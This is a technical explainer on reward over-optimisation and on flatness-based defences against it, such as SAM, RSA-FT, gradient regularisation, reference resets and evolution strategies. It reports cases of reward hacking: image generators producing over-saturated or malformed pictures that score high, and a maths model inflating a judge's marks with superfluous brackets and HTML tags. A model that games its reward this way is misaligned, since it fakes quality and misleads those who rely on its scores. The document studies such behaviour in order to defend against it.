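# Sharpness-aware minimisation and flattened rewards as defences against reward over-optimisation

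## What reward over-optimisation is, and what it means for a reward to be flat

Reward over-optimisation, also called reward hacking, occurs when further training raises the score of a generative model, such as a chatbot or image generator, while the quality its designers wanted stalls or falls. Designers first train the model to imitate a large body of text or images, then train it to raise a numerical score. Over-optimisation happens because the score only approximates what they want, which they can rarely measure directly. One family of defences is based on the guess that outputs that score well despite poor quality lie on narrow peaks of the score, so training that ignores narrow peaks should mostly avoid them. The best-known method in this family is sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which computes the gradient for each training step at nearby, slightly worse weights.

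### Proxy reward and true reward

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set the problem out with two functions. The true reward $R^*(s,a)$ is how good output $a$ really is as a reply to prompt $s$. Nobody can compute it. The proxy reward $R(s,a)$ is the score that training uses in its place. The policy $\pi$ is the model in training, seen as a distribution over outputs given a prompt, and training raises the policy's average proxy reward

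$$J = \mathbb{E}_{s,\;a\sim\pi(\cdot|s)}\,[R(s,a)]$$

in the hope that the average of $R^*$ rises with it. Over-optimisation is the case where $J$ rises and the average of $R^*$ does not. An exploit is a particular way of bringing that about. The proxy may be a reward model (a neural network fitted to human preferences), a fixed rule such as "the final answer matches the answer key", or a language model prompted to act as a judge.

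Kim and Sim (2026) give an image example in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*. They trained an image generator to raise its score on HPS v2.1, a reward model that predicts which pictures people prefer. The HPS score went up, but preference scores not used in training went down and the pictures looked worse. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) found similar problems with another generator, Janus-Pro, in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*. Training on HPS produced garish, over-saturated scenes, and every reward they tried led to defects such as warped tennis rackets and duplicated limbs. They then used HPS to score 202 pairs of images, each with one clean image and one with such a defect. The clean image scored higher in only 108 pairs, little better than chance, so training on HPS does little to discourage these defects.

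Ackermann and colleagues trained a small language model on grade-school maths problems, with a somewhat larger language model as judge. The judge received the problem, the correct answer and the model's reply, and marked the reply's correctness from 1 to 5. Without a safeguard, the marks climbed steeply, while accuracy on test problems peaked early and then collapsed. The replies filled with superfluous brackets and new HTML tags, and the judge gave them high marks even though it had the correct answer.

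### Reward models and the Bradley-Terry loss

Annotators who supply data for a reward model usually compare outputs instead of grading them. To turn comparisons into a score, developers assume the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons, in which the chance that a person prefers $a_1$ to $a_0$ depends only on the gap between their true rewards:

$$P(a_1 \succ a_0 \mid s) = \sigma\big(R^*(s,a_1)-R^*(s,a_0)\big), \qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

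A gap of zero means an even split, a gap of 1 means that about 73% of choices go to the better output, and a gap of 3 about 95%. The Bradley-Terry loss measures how badly a candidate reward $R$ predicts the recorded choices, with $a_w$ the winner and $a_l$ the loser of each pair:

$$\mathcal{L}_{BT} = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\big[\log \sigma\big(R(s,a_w)-R(s,a_l)\big)\big].$$

In *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) fitted an early reward model for images in this way, using 136,892 compared pairs. On test prompts, the model matched human choices 65.1% of the time, about as often as the annotators agreed with one another (65.3%).

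The reward model's loss is an average over pairs of outputs, which developers normally collect from the policy before training it against the reward model. As training changes the policy, it starts to produce kinds of outputs that the reward model was not trained on, and the loss on those outputs can rise even though the reward model has not changed. Measuring that rise directly would require new human comparisons throughout training. A large part of the appeal of sharpness is that developers can estimate it without those comparisons.

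### How the score reaches the policy

In direct reward backpropagation, which developers use for image generators, the reward model is a differentiable function of the picture. Training passes its gradient back through the picture and into the generator's weights $\theta$. If $x_0(\theta)$ is the finished image, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta\, r(x_0(\theta)) = \left(\frac{\partial x_0}{\partial \theta}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_{x} r(x_0).$$

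The generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it over about 20 to 50 steps. Backpropagating through every step takes a lot of memory and tends to go wrong. The four standard algorithms differ mainly in which steps they backpropagate through.

ReFL, which Xu and colleagues introduced along with ImageReward, picks one random step late in denoising (steps 30 to 40 of 40), predicts the finished image from there, and sends the gradient through that single step. DRaFT (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023, *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*) sends the gradient through the whole chain. Its variant DRaFT-K uses only the last K steps, and DRaFT-LV uses only the last one, averaging over several re-noised copies of the image to steady the gradient. AlignProp (Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues, 2023, *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models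 with Reward Backpropagation*) sends the gradient back through a random number of steps, from 0 to all 50. Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues adopted this after full backpropagation collapsed within two passes through the training data, with the generator drawing the same picture for every prompt. DRTune (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2024, *Deep Reward Supervisions for Tuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*) trains a handful of steps spaced evenly along the chain. It also blocks the gradient at the input of the denoising network, which reduces the computation needed to train the early steps and stops the gradient from exploding. *Reward Score Matching* (2026) describes DRaFT and DRaFT-K with a single formula, in which they differ only because DRaFT-K sets the reward's influence to zero outside the last K steps.

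The choice of steps affects what the generator can learn. Prabhudesai and colleagues found that early steps determine a picture's content and late steps determine its fine detail. When Wu and colleagues rewarded mirror symmetry, which depends on overall layout, DRTune reduced the asymmetry measure to 0.055, while every competing method stayed above 0.72.

Policy-gradient training needs no gradient from the reward. The policy produces some outputs, the proxy scores them, and training makes the high scorers more likely. The basic rule, REINFORCE, is

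$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[(R(s,a)-b(s))\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a|s)\big],$$

where the baseline $b(s)$ is a typical score for that prompt. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), now the usual choice for language models, samples a group of replies to the same prompt and takes the group's mean as the baseline, in its original form also dividing by the standard deviation. If one reply in four is correct and scores 1 while the others score 0, the correct one gets a weight of about +1.7 and each of the others about −0.6. GRPO also clips each update so that no single batch moves the policy far. Since only the numbers matter, the proxy can be a rule or a judge's written verdict.

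Direct backpropagation trains the generator using the vector $\nabla_x r$, the direction in which a tiny change of pixels raises the score fastest. Attackers compute the same kind of vector to fool image classifiers, and their attacks can greatly change a classifier's output while the picture looks unchanged to a person. Kim and Sim treat reward hacking in image generators as such an attack, carried out by the training process. Clark and colleagues used DRaFT to make adversarial examples on purpose. Policy gradients don't use this vector, so an exploit must appear among the sampled outputs before training can reinforce it.

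Some early evidence fits this account. In *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues (2024) trained Stable Diffusion on ImageReward by several methods. ReFL reached a score of 1.290 and policy gradients only 0.845, yet in human comparisons the policy-gradient images came first of five methods and ReFL's came fourth. ReFL may have done worse because it optimised the reward further. DRaFT is a fairer comparison because its score of 0.818 was close to that of policy gradients. Its images still ranked third, and they scored lower on a separate aesthetic measure than images from the generator before reward training. ReFL and DRaFT, which both use backpropagation, tended to produce over-detailed pictures with high-frequency noise. However, Zhang and colleagues ran the rival methods themselves and mixed the generator's original training objective into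 their own method. Policy gradients also don't always prevent over-optimisation, since the maths model with its brackets and tags learned from sampled scores alone.

### The KL penalty

The standard safeguard in both settings is a penalty on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Training then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[R(s,a)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big),$$

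where the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is usually the policy from before reward training and $\beta$ sets the strength. The reasoning is that the reward model learned from outputs like the reference model's, so it should stay accurate near them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the effect as tilting the reference towards high-reward responses. The best policy under the penalty is $\pi(a|s) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a|s)\,e^{R(s,a)/\beta}$. Suppose an exploit scores 2 points more than an honest answer. With $\beta = 1$ the tilt multiplies its odds by about 7. With $\beta = 0.1$ it multiplies them by about 485 million, so an exploit that the reference model would produce once per million honest answers becomes the normal reply.

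A strong penalty therefore works, but it discourages moves towards better answers as much as moves towards exploits. Ackermann and colleagues note that it slows training and may bring no gain, and that recent projects have dropped it for rule-based rewards. Kim, Lee and Yoon (2026), in *Flat-RLVR*, leave it out because they say it hinders exploration in reasoning tasks. Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, compared image generators trained with and without it. The penalised runs gained reward more slowly, but at comparable reward both showed similar hacking, judged by eye, which suggests that the penalty mostly delayed the hacking. The underlying reason, according to *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), is that the penalty limits how far the policy may move but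 does not correct the faulty proxy.

### Four surfaces that can be flat

A defence based on flatness is meant to influence what kind of maximum training reaches, without forcing the policy to stay close to its starting point. But the literature uses "flat" to describe four different surfaces.

| Surface | What one shifts slightly | What should barely change |
|---|---|---|
| Reward over outputs | the finished image or text | its proxy reward |
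| Expected reward over policy weights | the policy's parameters | the average reward of what it then produces |
| Supervised loss over weights | a predictor's parameters | its error on fixed, labelled examples |
| Reward over output distributions | the policy's whole distribution, within a KL limit | the average reward under the shifted distribution |

Kim and Sim's measure of reward sharpness belongs to the surface over outputs. It is the average drop from an image's reward to the lowest reward within a small distance $\rho$, the perturbation radius:

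$$S = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[r(x) - \min_{\|\epsilon\|<\rho} r(x+\epsilon)\Big].$$

Small changes are easy to define for images, because pixel values can vary by arbitrarily small amounts. Ackermann and colleagues concede that distance is harder to define between text replies, since one word can't change gradually into another. They suggest measuring it in a model's internal representations, where replies with similar meanings should lie close together.

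Lee and Yoon (2025), in *Flat Reward in Policy Parameter Space Implies Robust Reinforcement Learning*, study expected reward as a surface over policy weights. They call a maximum flat with radius $\mathcal{E}$ if no shift of the weights up to that size changes the expected reward. In their opening example, an agent has to cross a map with a very narrow gap between two obstacles. Ordinary training produces the shortest path, which runs close to the obstacles, while training with SAM produces a path that keeps a safer distance. The task's reward was not in question, so flatness protected the agent against errors in its own actions rather than against a wrong reward. Kim, Lee and Yoon seek flatness on the same kind of surface to keep a reasoning model's correct solutions varied.

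SAM comes from supervised learning, where researchers have long associated flat minima of the loss with better performance on unseen data. That benefit concerns the gap between performance on the training sample and on the population it came from. A faulty proxy is a different problem, because it would remain faulty even with unlimited prompts. Ackermann and colleagues observe that the supervised result, applied directly, would predict similar proxy scores on training and test prompts, and that further argument is needed to conclude that the proxy is accurate.

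The surface over output distributions appears in Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, who want a model to keep its safety training when someone later fine-tunes it for another task. They maximise the worst average reward over all distributions within a KL distance $\rho$ of the policy, and say outright that this differs from flatness in parameter space. For small $\rho$ their objective is roughly

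$$\mathbb{E}[r] - \sqrt{2\rho\,\mathrm{Var}(r)},$$

so it penalises spread in the rewards of outputs that the policy already produces. It contains no notion of two outputs being alike. A policy that gave the same high-scoring exploit every time would have no spread at all and would count as perfectly flat, even if changing one pixel or one bracket destroyed the score.

### The narrow-peak hypothesis

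The defences rest on the hypothesis that exploits sit on narrow peaks of the proxy reward and good outputs on broad ones. Kim and Sim argue that, for images, the reward model should be most trustworthy where its surface is locally flat, and that steep regions should mark disagreement with human preference. Ackermann and colleagues claim, more cautiously, that reward hacking "often" corresponds to sharp maxima. Suppose good outputs form a broad hill of height 8 and an exploit forms a spike of height 10, thinner than the perturbation radius. Ordinary training climbs the spike. If training instead uses the flattened reward, here the lowest value within that radius of each output, the hill keeps nearly all its height and the spike drops to the level of its surroundings.

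There is a decent argument that steepness at a scale too small for people to notice is a sign of error. Two pictures that a person cannot tell apart are equally good to that person, so a proxy that scores them very differently must be wrong about at least one. But a proxy can be flat and still wrong, and the hypothesis holds only if exploits are usually steep. Over-saturated colour may be a flat exploit, since a slightly less garish picture is still garish and may well score almost as high. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that a proxy could have flat but wrong maxima and that their method might then steer training towards them, though they did not see this in their experiments.

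A more general doubt came up in *Replacing RL w/ Parameter-based Evolutionary Strategies*, a 2025 discussion on the forum LessWrong about a training method that perturbs a model's weights. One commenter saw no reason why reward hacking should be a more "brittle" strategy than honest work. The reward function doesn't distinguish between the two as the designers do, so it would be odd if something as simple as sensitivity to weight changes happened to separate them. The thread also contains a proposal to plot the reward near hacked solutions and see whether it looks any different from the reward elsewhere.

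## How perturbing inputs and weights flattens the training objective

A flattening method replaces the proxy reward at a point with the lowest or average proxy reward around it. The point may be an image or a setting of the policy's weights. How well this works against a false peak depends mostly on the peak's width.

### Three peaks

Suppose that outputs lie along a line and that every peak of the proxy reward has the same bell shape,

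$$r(x) = h\,e^{-x^2/2s^2},$$

where $h$ is the height, $s$ the width (standard deviation) and $x$ the distance from the top. A true peak, where the outputs really are good, has height 1 and width 1. One false peak has height 1.5 and width 0.05, and another has height 1.5 and width 1. At the top of a peak, the worst reward within a distance $\rho$ is $h\,e^{-\rho^2/2s^2}$. The average reward under Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ is $hs/\sqrt{s^2+\sigma^2}$. With $\rho$ and $\sigma$ both at 0.1, the values are:

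| Peak | Raw height | Width | Worst case within 0.1 | Average under noise of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 1 | 1 | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| False, narrow | 1.5 | 0.05 | 0.203 | 0.671 |
| False, broad | 1.5 | 1 | 1.49 | 1.49 |

On the raw reward, both false peaks are higher than the true peak. Averaging and taking the worst case each lower the narrow false peak below the true one, but the worst case lowers it much more. If the narrow peak had height 2.3, it would still be higher than the true peak after averaging (1.03 against 0.995), but its worst-case value would be only 0.31. The broad false peak stays above the true peak at any radius, because flattening lowers both by the same proportion.

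The wider the false peak, the larger the radius $\rho$ must be. At $\rho = 0.01$, the narrow false peak still has a worst-case value of 1.47, and $\rho$ must exceed about 0.045 before the true peak has the higher worst-case value. At $\rho = 0.1$, any false peak of height 1.5 that is wider than about 0.11 still has a higher worst-case value than the true peak.

Flattening also lowers the narrow peak without removing it, so its top is still a local maximum of the flattened reward. At a distance of 0.1 from the top, the raw reward has a slope of 8.1 and the worst-case reward a slope of only 0.04, so very little draws training towards the peak from there. For comparison, the steepest part of the true peak has a slope of 0.61. In this example, flattening does more to keep a policy from climbing the exploit than to get it down again afterwards.

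### From the worst case to the gradient norm

An image has hundreds of thousands of colour values and a policy may have billions of weights, so training can't search a whole neighbourhood for its lowest reward. The usual shortcut treats the reward as a straight slope over short distances:

$$r(x+\delta) \approx r(x) + \delta^\top \nabla r(x).$$

Among all shifts $\delta$ of length at most $\rho$, the one that lowers the right-hand side most points directly against the gradient. It is $\delta^* = -\rho\,\nabla r(x)/\|\nabla r(x)\|$, and substituting it gives

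$$\min_{\|\delta\|\le\rho} r(x+\delta) \;\approx\; r(x) - \rho\,\|\nabla r(x)\|.$$

To first order, the worst-case reward is the reward minus $\rho$ times the gradient norm. The same is true if the shift applies to the policy's weights and $r$ stands for expected reward. Methods that perturb inputs or weights are therefore closely related to methods that penalise the gradient norm.

The approximation fails at an exact peak, where the gradient is zero. Calculating $\delta^*$ there involves dividing zero by zero, so it has no direction, and the formula predicts no drop. For the narrow false peak it would give 1.5 instead of 0.203. Very near the peak, the result depends on how a method uses the approximation. At a distance of 0.001, subtracting $\rho$ times the gradient norm lowers the narrow peak only to 1.44. Using the gradient only for direction, moving the full 0.1 and evaluating the reward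 again gives 0.195, which is close to the true worst case. Most of the perturbation methods below take this second approach.

### Sharpness-aware minimisation

Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, introduced SAM for supervised learning. Ordinary training looks for weights $w$ with a low loss $L(w)$. SAM looks for weights whose whole neighbourhood has a low loss:

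$$\min_w \; \max_{\|v\|\le\rho} L(w+v).$$

The worst neighbour is the one with the highest loss. In reward training, the loss is the negative of the reward, so this is the neighbour with the lowest reward.

Each update has two steps. The first computes the gradient at the current weights and uses it to find the approximate worst neighbour. The second computes the gradient again at that neighbour and applies it to the original weights, with learning rate $\eta$:

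$$v = \rho\,\frac{\nabla L(w)}{\|\nabla L(w)\|}, \qquad w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\nabla L(w+v).$$

The shift $v$ depends on $w$, so an exact derivative of the worst-case loss would contain a further term. Foret and colleagues drop this term to save time, and in an initial experiment they found that keeping it made the results worse.

The second gradient carries information about curvature. If $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, then for small $\rho$

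$$\nabla L(w+v) \approx \nabla L(w) + \rho\,\frac{H\nabla L(w)}{\|\nabla L(w)\|} = \nabla\big(L(w) + \rho\,\|\nabla L(w)\|\big),$$

which is the gradient-norm penalty from above, in a loss's sign. Take a single positive weight and a valley $L = \tfrac12 c w^2$. The ordinary gradient is $cw$ and SAM's is $c(w+\rho)$, so SAM adds $c\rho$. With $\rho = 0.05$ that is an extra 5 in a steep valley with $c = 100$ and an extra 0.05 in a gentle one with $c = 1$. The larger step makes it harder for training to settle in the steep valley.

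The radius is SAM's only additional setting. Foret and colleagues tried values from 0.01 to 0.5 and recommend 0.05 as a default. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled photographs, SAM cut one network's test error from 2.2% to 1.6%. When training runs on several chips, each chip computes its own shift from its share of the examples. Foret and colleagues advise against synchronising these shifts, because SAM works better without synchronisation. So in practice, the "worst case" is the worst for a small group of examples, not for the whole training set.

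### Earlier forms of the idea

The min-max form is older than SAM. In adversarial training, which Madry and colleagues proposed in 2017 to protect image classifiers from attack, the shift applies to the picture:

$$\min_w \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\rho} L(w;\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big],$$

where $y$ is the correct label. Training usually finds $\delta$ by several small uphill steps instead of one. Randomised smoothing, from 2019, is the averaging counterpart. It leaves a finished classifier as it is, adds Gaussian noise to the picture many times, and takes the most frequent answer. Kim and Sim cite it as their inspiration for making a fixed reward model more robust without retraining it.

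In 2020, *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* combined shifts of the input with shifts of the classifier's weights. *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) found that small weight shifts improved resistance to attack somewhat, while large ones reduced it significantly. The paper's explanation is that defending against large weight shifts uses up limited capacity that the network needs for defending against altered images.

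*On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2024) first compares input and weight shifts in a single linear layer, which multiplies its input $x$ by a weight matrix $W$. Shifting the input by $\delta$ gives $Wx + W\delta$, and shifting the weights by a matrix $V$ gives $Wx + Vx$. Either way, the later layers receive the original signal $Wx$ plus a disturbance, so a network that tolerates one disturbance should tolerate the other to some degree.

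They then work through a toy classifier with one robust feature, which small shifts can't overturn, and many weak features, which small shifts can overturn. Both methods make the classifier rely more on the robust feature. If the weak features have an average strength of 0.2 and the radius is 0.1, their formulas imply that adversarial training doubles the robust feature's relative weight, while SAM raises it by about 0.7%. In one of their experiments with real images, SAM raised accuracy under attack from 3.4% to 25.4% and slightly improved accuracy on clean images. Adversarial training reached more than 50% under attack, but its accuracy on clean images fell from 76% to between 58% and 64%. Weight perturbation therefore gives some of the protection of input perturbation, with less loss of accuracy on clean images.

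The closest ancestor of a flattened reward comes from image generation. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2021), in *FuseDream*, used CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a text, to steer an image generator. They left the generator's weights alone and searched over its input code for the picture with the highest score. Starting from a dog and asking for "a photo of a cat", they obtained a picture with a much higher cat score that was still a dog, with slightly different colours. Their remedy, AugCLIP, averages the score over random alterations of the picture:

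$$s_{\text{AugCLIP}}(T, I) = \mathbb{E}_{I' \sim \pi(\cdot|I)}\big[s_{\text{CLIP}}(T, I')\big],$$

where $T$ is the text, $I$ the picture and $\pi(\cdot|I)$ a distribution over altered copies with random recolouring, shifting, resizing and cut-out patches. An exploit now has to raise the score of most of the copies at once. With AugCLIP the dog soon became a white cat. Maximising AugCLIP also raised the plain CLIP score by a similar amount, whereas maximising plain CLIP did not raise AugCLIP in the same way.

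These alterations are large and visible. Liu and colleagues could use them because CLIP had learned from pictures with varied colours and viewpoints, so a good match should remain good after them. They defined a picture's neighbourhood as the versions that keep its subject, even if their pixel values differ greatly.

### Perturbing the generated image

Kim and Sim's input perturbation applies the worst-case version to direct reward backpropagation. The generator produces an image $x_0(\theta)$, and the reward model scores it. Training then computes the gradient of the score with respect to the image, rescales it to length $\rho$, and moves the image against it:

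$$\delta = -\rho\,\frac{\nabla_x r(x_0(\theta))}{\|\nabla_x r(x_0(\theta))\|}.$$

Training raises the reward model's score for the shifted image $x_0(\theta)+\delta$. With $\delta$ held constant, this differs from ordinary direct reward backpropagation only in that the generator receives $\nabla_x r(x_0+\delta)$ instead of $\nabla_x r(x_0)$. If a pixel pattern's score depends on an extremely precise arrangement, the shift breaks the arrangement and the gradient no longer directs the generator towards it. The two gradients are nearly the same when the score depends on broader features of the image.

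Kim and Sim keep the reward model's weights fixed, partly because training a reward model to resist attack would take a more expressive model and a lot of labelled data. They find the shift in a single step because one-step sharpness tracked preference scores better than multi-step versions did. They mention Gaussian averaging as an alternative but don't use it because it is slower.

They tried radii of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 and settled on 0.01. That is tiny if $\rho$ bounds the length of the shift over the whole image, as in the formula. A 512 by 512 pixel picture has 786,432 colour values, so a shift of length 0.01 spread evenly over them changes each by about 0.00001. One brightness step in an ordinary digital picture is about 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1, hundreds of times larger. The neighbourhood therefore contains only pictures that a person could not tell apart, while FuseDream's recolouring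 and cut-outs change the picture far more.

### RSA-FT: perturbing the image and the weights together

Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning (RSA-FT), Kim and Sim's full method, adds a SAM-like shift of the generator's weights. It has its own radius $\rho_w$, also 0.01 after a similar search. One training step goes as follows:

1. Draw the starting noise $x_T$ and a prompt $c$.
2. Generate the image $x_0(\theta)$ with the current weights.
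3. Compute the image shift $\delta$ from the reward's gradient at that image.
4. Compute the weight shift from the reward's gradient with respect to the weights, $v = -\rho_w\,\nabla_\theta r/\|\nabla_\theta r\|$.
5. Generate the image again from the same noise and prompt with the weights $\theta+v$, add the $\delta$ from step 3, and score the result. Use the gradient of this score to update the original weights $\theta$.

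The objective in the last step is

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\big[r\big(x_0(\theta+v)+\delta\big)\big].$$

Step 3 uses the unperturbed weights, so $\delta$ is the approximate worst shift for the first image, while step 5 adds it to a second, slightly different image. RSA-FT does not look for the worst combination of the two shifts. For small radii the mismatch has little effect. Expanding the objective to first order gives

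$$r(x_0(\theta)) - \rho\,\|\nabla_x r\| - \rho_w\,\|\nabla_\theta r\|,$$

in which each shift contributes its own penalty, and the interaction between them appears only in smaller, second-order terms. The shortcut also saves work, because the gradient with respect to the image is a by-product of computing the gradient with respect to the weights.

A weight shift matters only through the images it produces, but combining it with an image shift can still help because the two reach different images. The image shift can alter every pixel independently, including in ways that the generator would never draw. The weight shift changes the image by roughly $\frac{\partial x_0}{\partial\theta}v$, so it reaches only images that a slightly different generator would produce from the same noise. Kim and Sim therefore treat the two as one flattened reward with two definitions of distance between images.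 A weight shift can slightly change a whole object or colour scheme, so it could expose some exploits that survive fine pixel noise. In most of their experiments, each shift helped when used alone, although using both generally scored best.

### Gradient regularisation by finite differences

If the worst-case reward is roughly the reward minus a multiple of the gradient norm, a developer can skip the search and penalise the norm directly. Gradient regularisation (GR) uses the squared norm:

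$$\tilde L(\theta) = L(\theta) + \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\|\nabla L(\theta)\|^2,$$

where $\gamma$ sets the strength. The gradient of this objective is $\nabla L + \gamma H\nabla L$. The matrix $H$ is far too large to store for a language model, since it has one row and one column for every weight, but training needs only its product with one vector.

Karakida, Takase and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Gradient Regularization in Deep Learning*, compared two ways of getting that product. One differentiates the gradient computation itself. The other, finite differences, computes the ordinary gradient twice, at two nearby points:

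$$H\nabla L(\theta) \approx \frac{\nabla L(\theta + \varepsilon\nabla L(\theta)) - \nabla L(\theta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is a constant that sets how far the second point lies from the first. By their count, an ordinary gradient takes about three matrix multiplications per layer, finite differences take six and the direct method nine. They also found that finite differences gave better test accuracy with a fairly large $\varepsilon$, around 0.1, possibly because the formula averages curvature along the whole step, while the exact derivative measures it only at the starting point.

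Ackermann and colleagues brought this method to reward training for language models. Their procedure generates a batch of replies, scores them, and computes a policy gradient $g_1$ at the current weights. It moves the weights to $\theta + \varepsilon g_1$, computes a second gradient $g_2$ there, and restores the original weights. The optimiser then receives

$$g = g_1 + \frac{\gamma}{\varepsilon}\,(g_2 - g_1).$$

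Since these are gradients of a loss, the move goes towards lower reward, as in SAM. When $\gamma = \varepsilon$ the fraction equals 1, the two copies of $g_1$ cancel, and $g = g_2$. The update is then simply the gradient at the perturbed weights. Karakida and colleagues point out the same identity, and their best results with image classifiers lay on or near the line $\gamma = \varepsilon$. Ackermann and colleagues used 0.001 for both constants in their mathematical reasoning runs, so those runs amount to SAM with one difference in the length of the shift. (The update formula in their main text has $\gamma/2$ in place of $\gamma$, which would give the average of $g_1$ and $g_2$. Their pseudocode has no half, in line with Karakida and colleagues' derivation.)

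SAM always moves the weights a distance $\rho$, while GR moves them $\varepsilon$ times the gradient norm. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, a gradient of norm 1 moves the weights by 0.001 and a gradient of norm 0.1 moves them by 0.0001. Ackermann and colleagues clip the norm of $g_1$ at 10, so the shift never exceeds 0.01. Because GR does not divide by the gradient norm, it avoids division by zero at an exact peak. It can discourage a policy from climbing a steep slope, but it has no effect at the peak itself, where its neighbourhood and penalty both shrink to zero.

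In the experiments with learned reward models, the team kept $\varepsilon$ at 0.001 and tuned $\gamma$ over values up to 0.1. With $\gamma = 0.03$, the update becomes $30g_2 - 29g_1$. This goes well past $g_2$, the gradient at the perturbed weights, in the direction of $g_2 - g_1$, and penalises curvature much more heavily than a SAM step with the same shift. These runs use GR in the full sense, so their results do not automatically carry over to SAM.

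Ackermann and colleagues take two shortcuts that affect what the method measures. First, they shift only the main blocks of the network, not the layers that convert words to numbers and back, which they suspect have an outsized effect on the model when shifted. Second, they compute $g_2$ with the existing replies and rewards. Strictly, they should sample new replies from the perturbed policy, or weight each old reply by the ratio of its probability under the perturbed policy to its probability under the original. The ratios they measured ranged from about 0.6 to 1.4, so the two policies were fairly close. In a small comparison with one run per setting, reusing the replies without reweighting did best at three of four regularisation strengths, perhaps because fresh samples add noise to the gradient.

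Because GR reuses the batch of replies, the proxy also never scores anything that the perturbed policy would write, so GR does not directly test whether nearby replies earn much less. It uses only the differences in reward among the replies in the batch and how the gradient of their probabilities changes. If every reply close to an exploit would score badly, GR cannot detect this unless some of those replies happen to be in the batch.

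### Reference resets

Reference resets keep the KL penalty but change the policy it compares against. After a fixed number of updates, usually 200 in Ackermann and colleagues' experiments, the current policy becomes the new reference, and training continues with the same penalty strength $\beta$. The technique comes from the 2025 ProRL project, which reset the reference when the reward stopped rising, to keep the penalty from outweighing the reward.

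Ackermann and colleagues give it a different explanation. Gradient descent moves in steps of finite size, and Barrett and Dherin showed in 2021 that such steps approximately follow a smooth descent on a slightly altered loss,

$$L(\theta) + \frac{\eta}{4}\,\|\nabla L(\theta)\|^2.$$

Ordinary training thus contains a weak gradient penalty of its own. The penalty has little influence while the reward is still climbing, but once the reward levels off, it can gradually move the policy to a flatter part of the plateau. Ackermann and colleagues saw the gradient norm fall substantially only after the reward had stagnated, so they keep training past that point before each reset. The next round then begins from a flatter place, where they expect the proxy to be more accurate. The formula applies to plain gradient descent, but they train with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each weight's step, so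 the formula only approximates the mechanism.

The objective may explain why the gradient norm jumps after each reset. On a plateau, the gradients of the reward and the KL penalty cancel. A reset makes the KL divergence zero and removes the penalty's gradient, leaving only the reward's. A small total gradient before a reset may therefore reflect this cancellation rather than a flat reward, so Ackermann and colleagues also measured sharpness separately, by shifting the weights at random.

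Resets also loosen the limit on how far the policy can move. If every round reaches its optimum, the policy after $k$ rounds is

$$\pi^k(a|s) \propto \pi^1(a|s)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{k\,R(s,a)}{\beta}\right),$$

where $\pi^1$ is the initial policy. This is the same policy that a single round would reach with the weaker penalty $\beta/k$. Five rounds at $\beta = 0.3$ should end where one long round at $\beta = 0.06$ ends. At $\beta = 1$, five rounds would multiply the odds of an exploit with a 2-point advantage by about 22,000, instead of 7 after one round. At the optimum, then, resets offer no protection that a weaker penalty would lack. Any advantage must come from the route that training takes, and from its stopping short of the optimum. Ackermann and colleagues did find a higher true reward with resets than with the equivalent fixed penalty, which fits their account.

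### Evolution strategies

Evolution strategies, the subject of the LessWrong thread, flatten by averaging. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, applied them to all the weights of language models with up to 8 billion parameters. Each update makes 30 copies of the model and adds different Gaussian noise to the weights of each, giving $\theta + \sigma\epsilon_n$. Every copy answers the training prompts, always choosing the likeliest next token, so that differences in reward come from the weights and not from random sampling. The rewards are then put on a common scale by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation, and these scaled rewards $Z_n$ weight the noise vectors:

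$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} Z_n\,\epsilon_n,$$

with $N = 30$ and learning rate $\alpha$. If three copies scored 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, their weights would be −1.22, 0 and +1.22. The model would move away from the first copy's noise and towards the third's.

This update raises an average because of an identity for Gaussian noise:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_\epsilon\big[R(\theta+\sigma\epsilon)\big] = \frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}_\epsilon\big[R(\theta+\sigma\epsilon)\,\epsilon\big].$$

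Here $R(\theta)$ is the reward that a model with weights $\theta$ earns. The left side is the slope of the averaged reward, and the weighted sum estimates the right side, apart from the rescaling. The method doesn't need the gradient of the reward or of the model, so it works even where the reward jumps.

Averaging also behaves differently at a peak. Noise in opposite directions is equally likely, so the first-order effects cancel, and for small noise

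$$\mathbb{E}_\epsilon\big[R(\theta+\sigma\epsilon)\big] \approx R(\theta) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}\,H_R(\theta),$$

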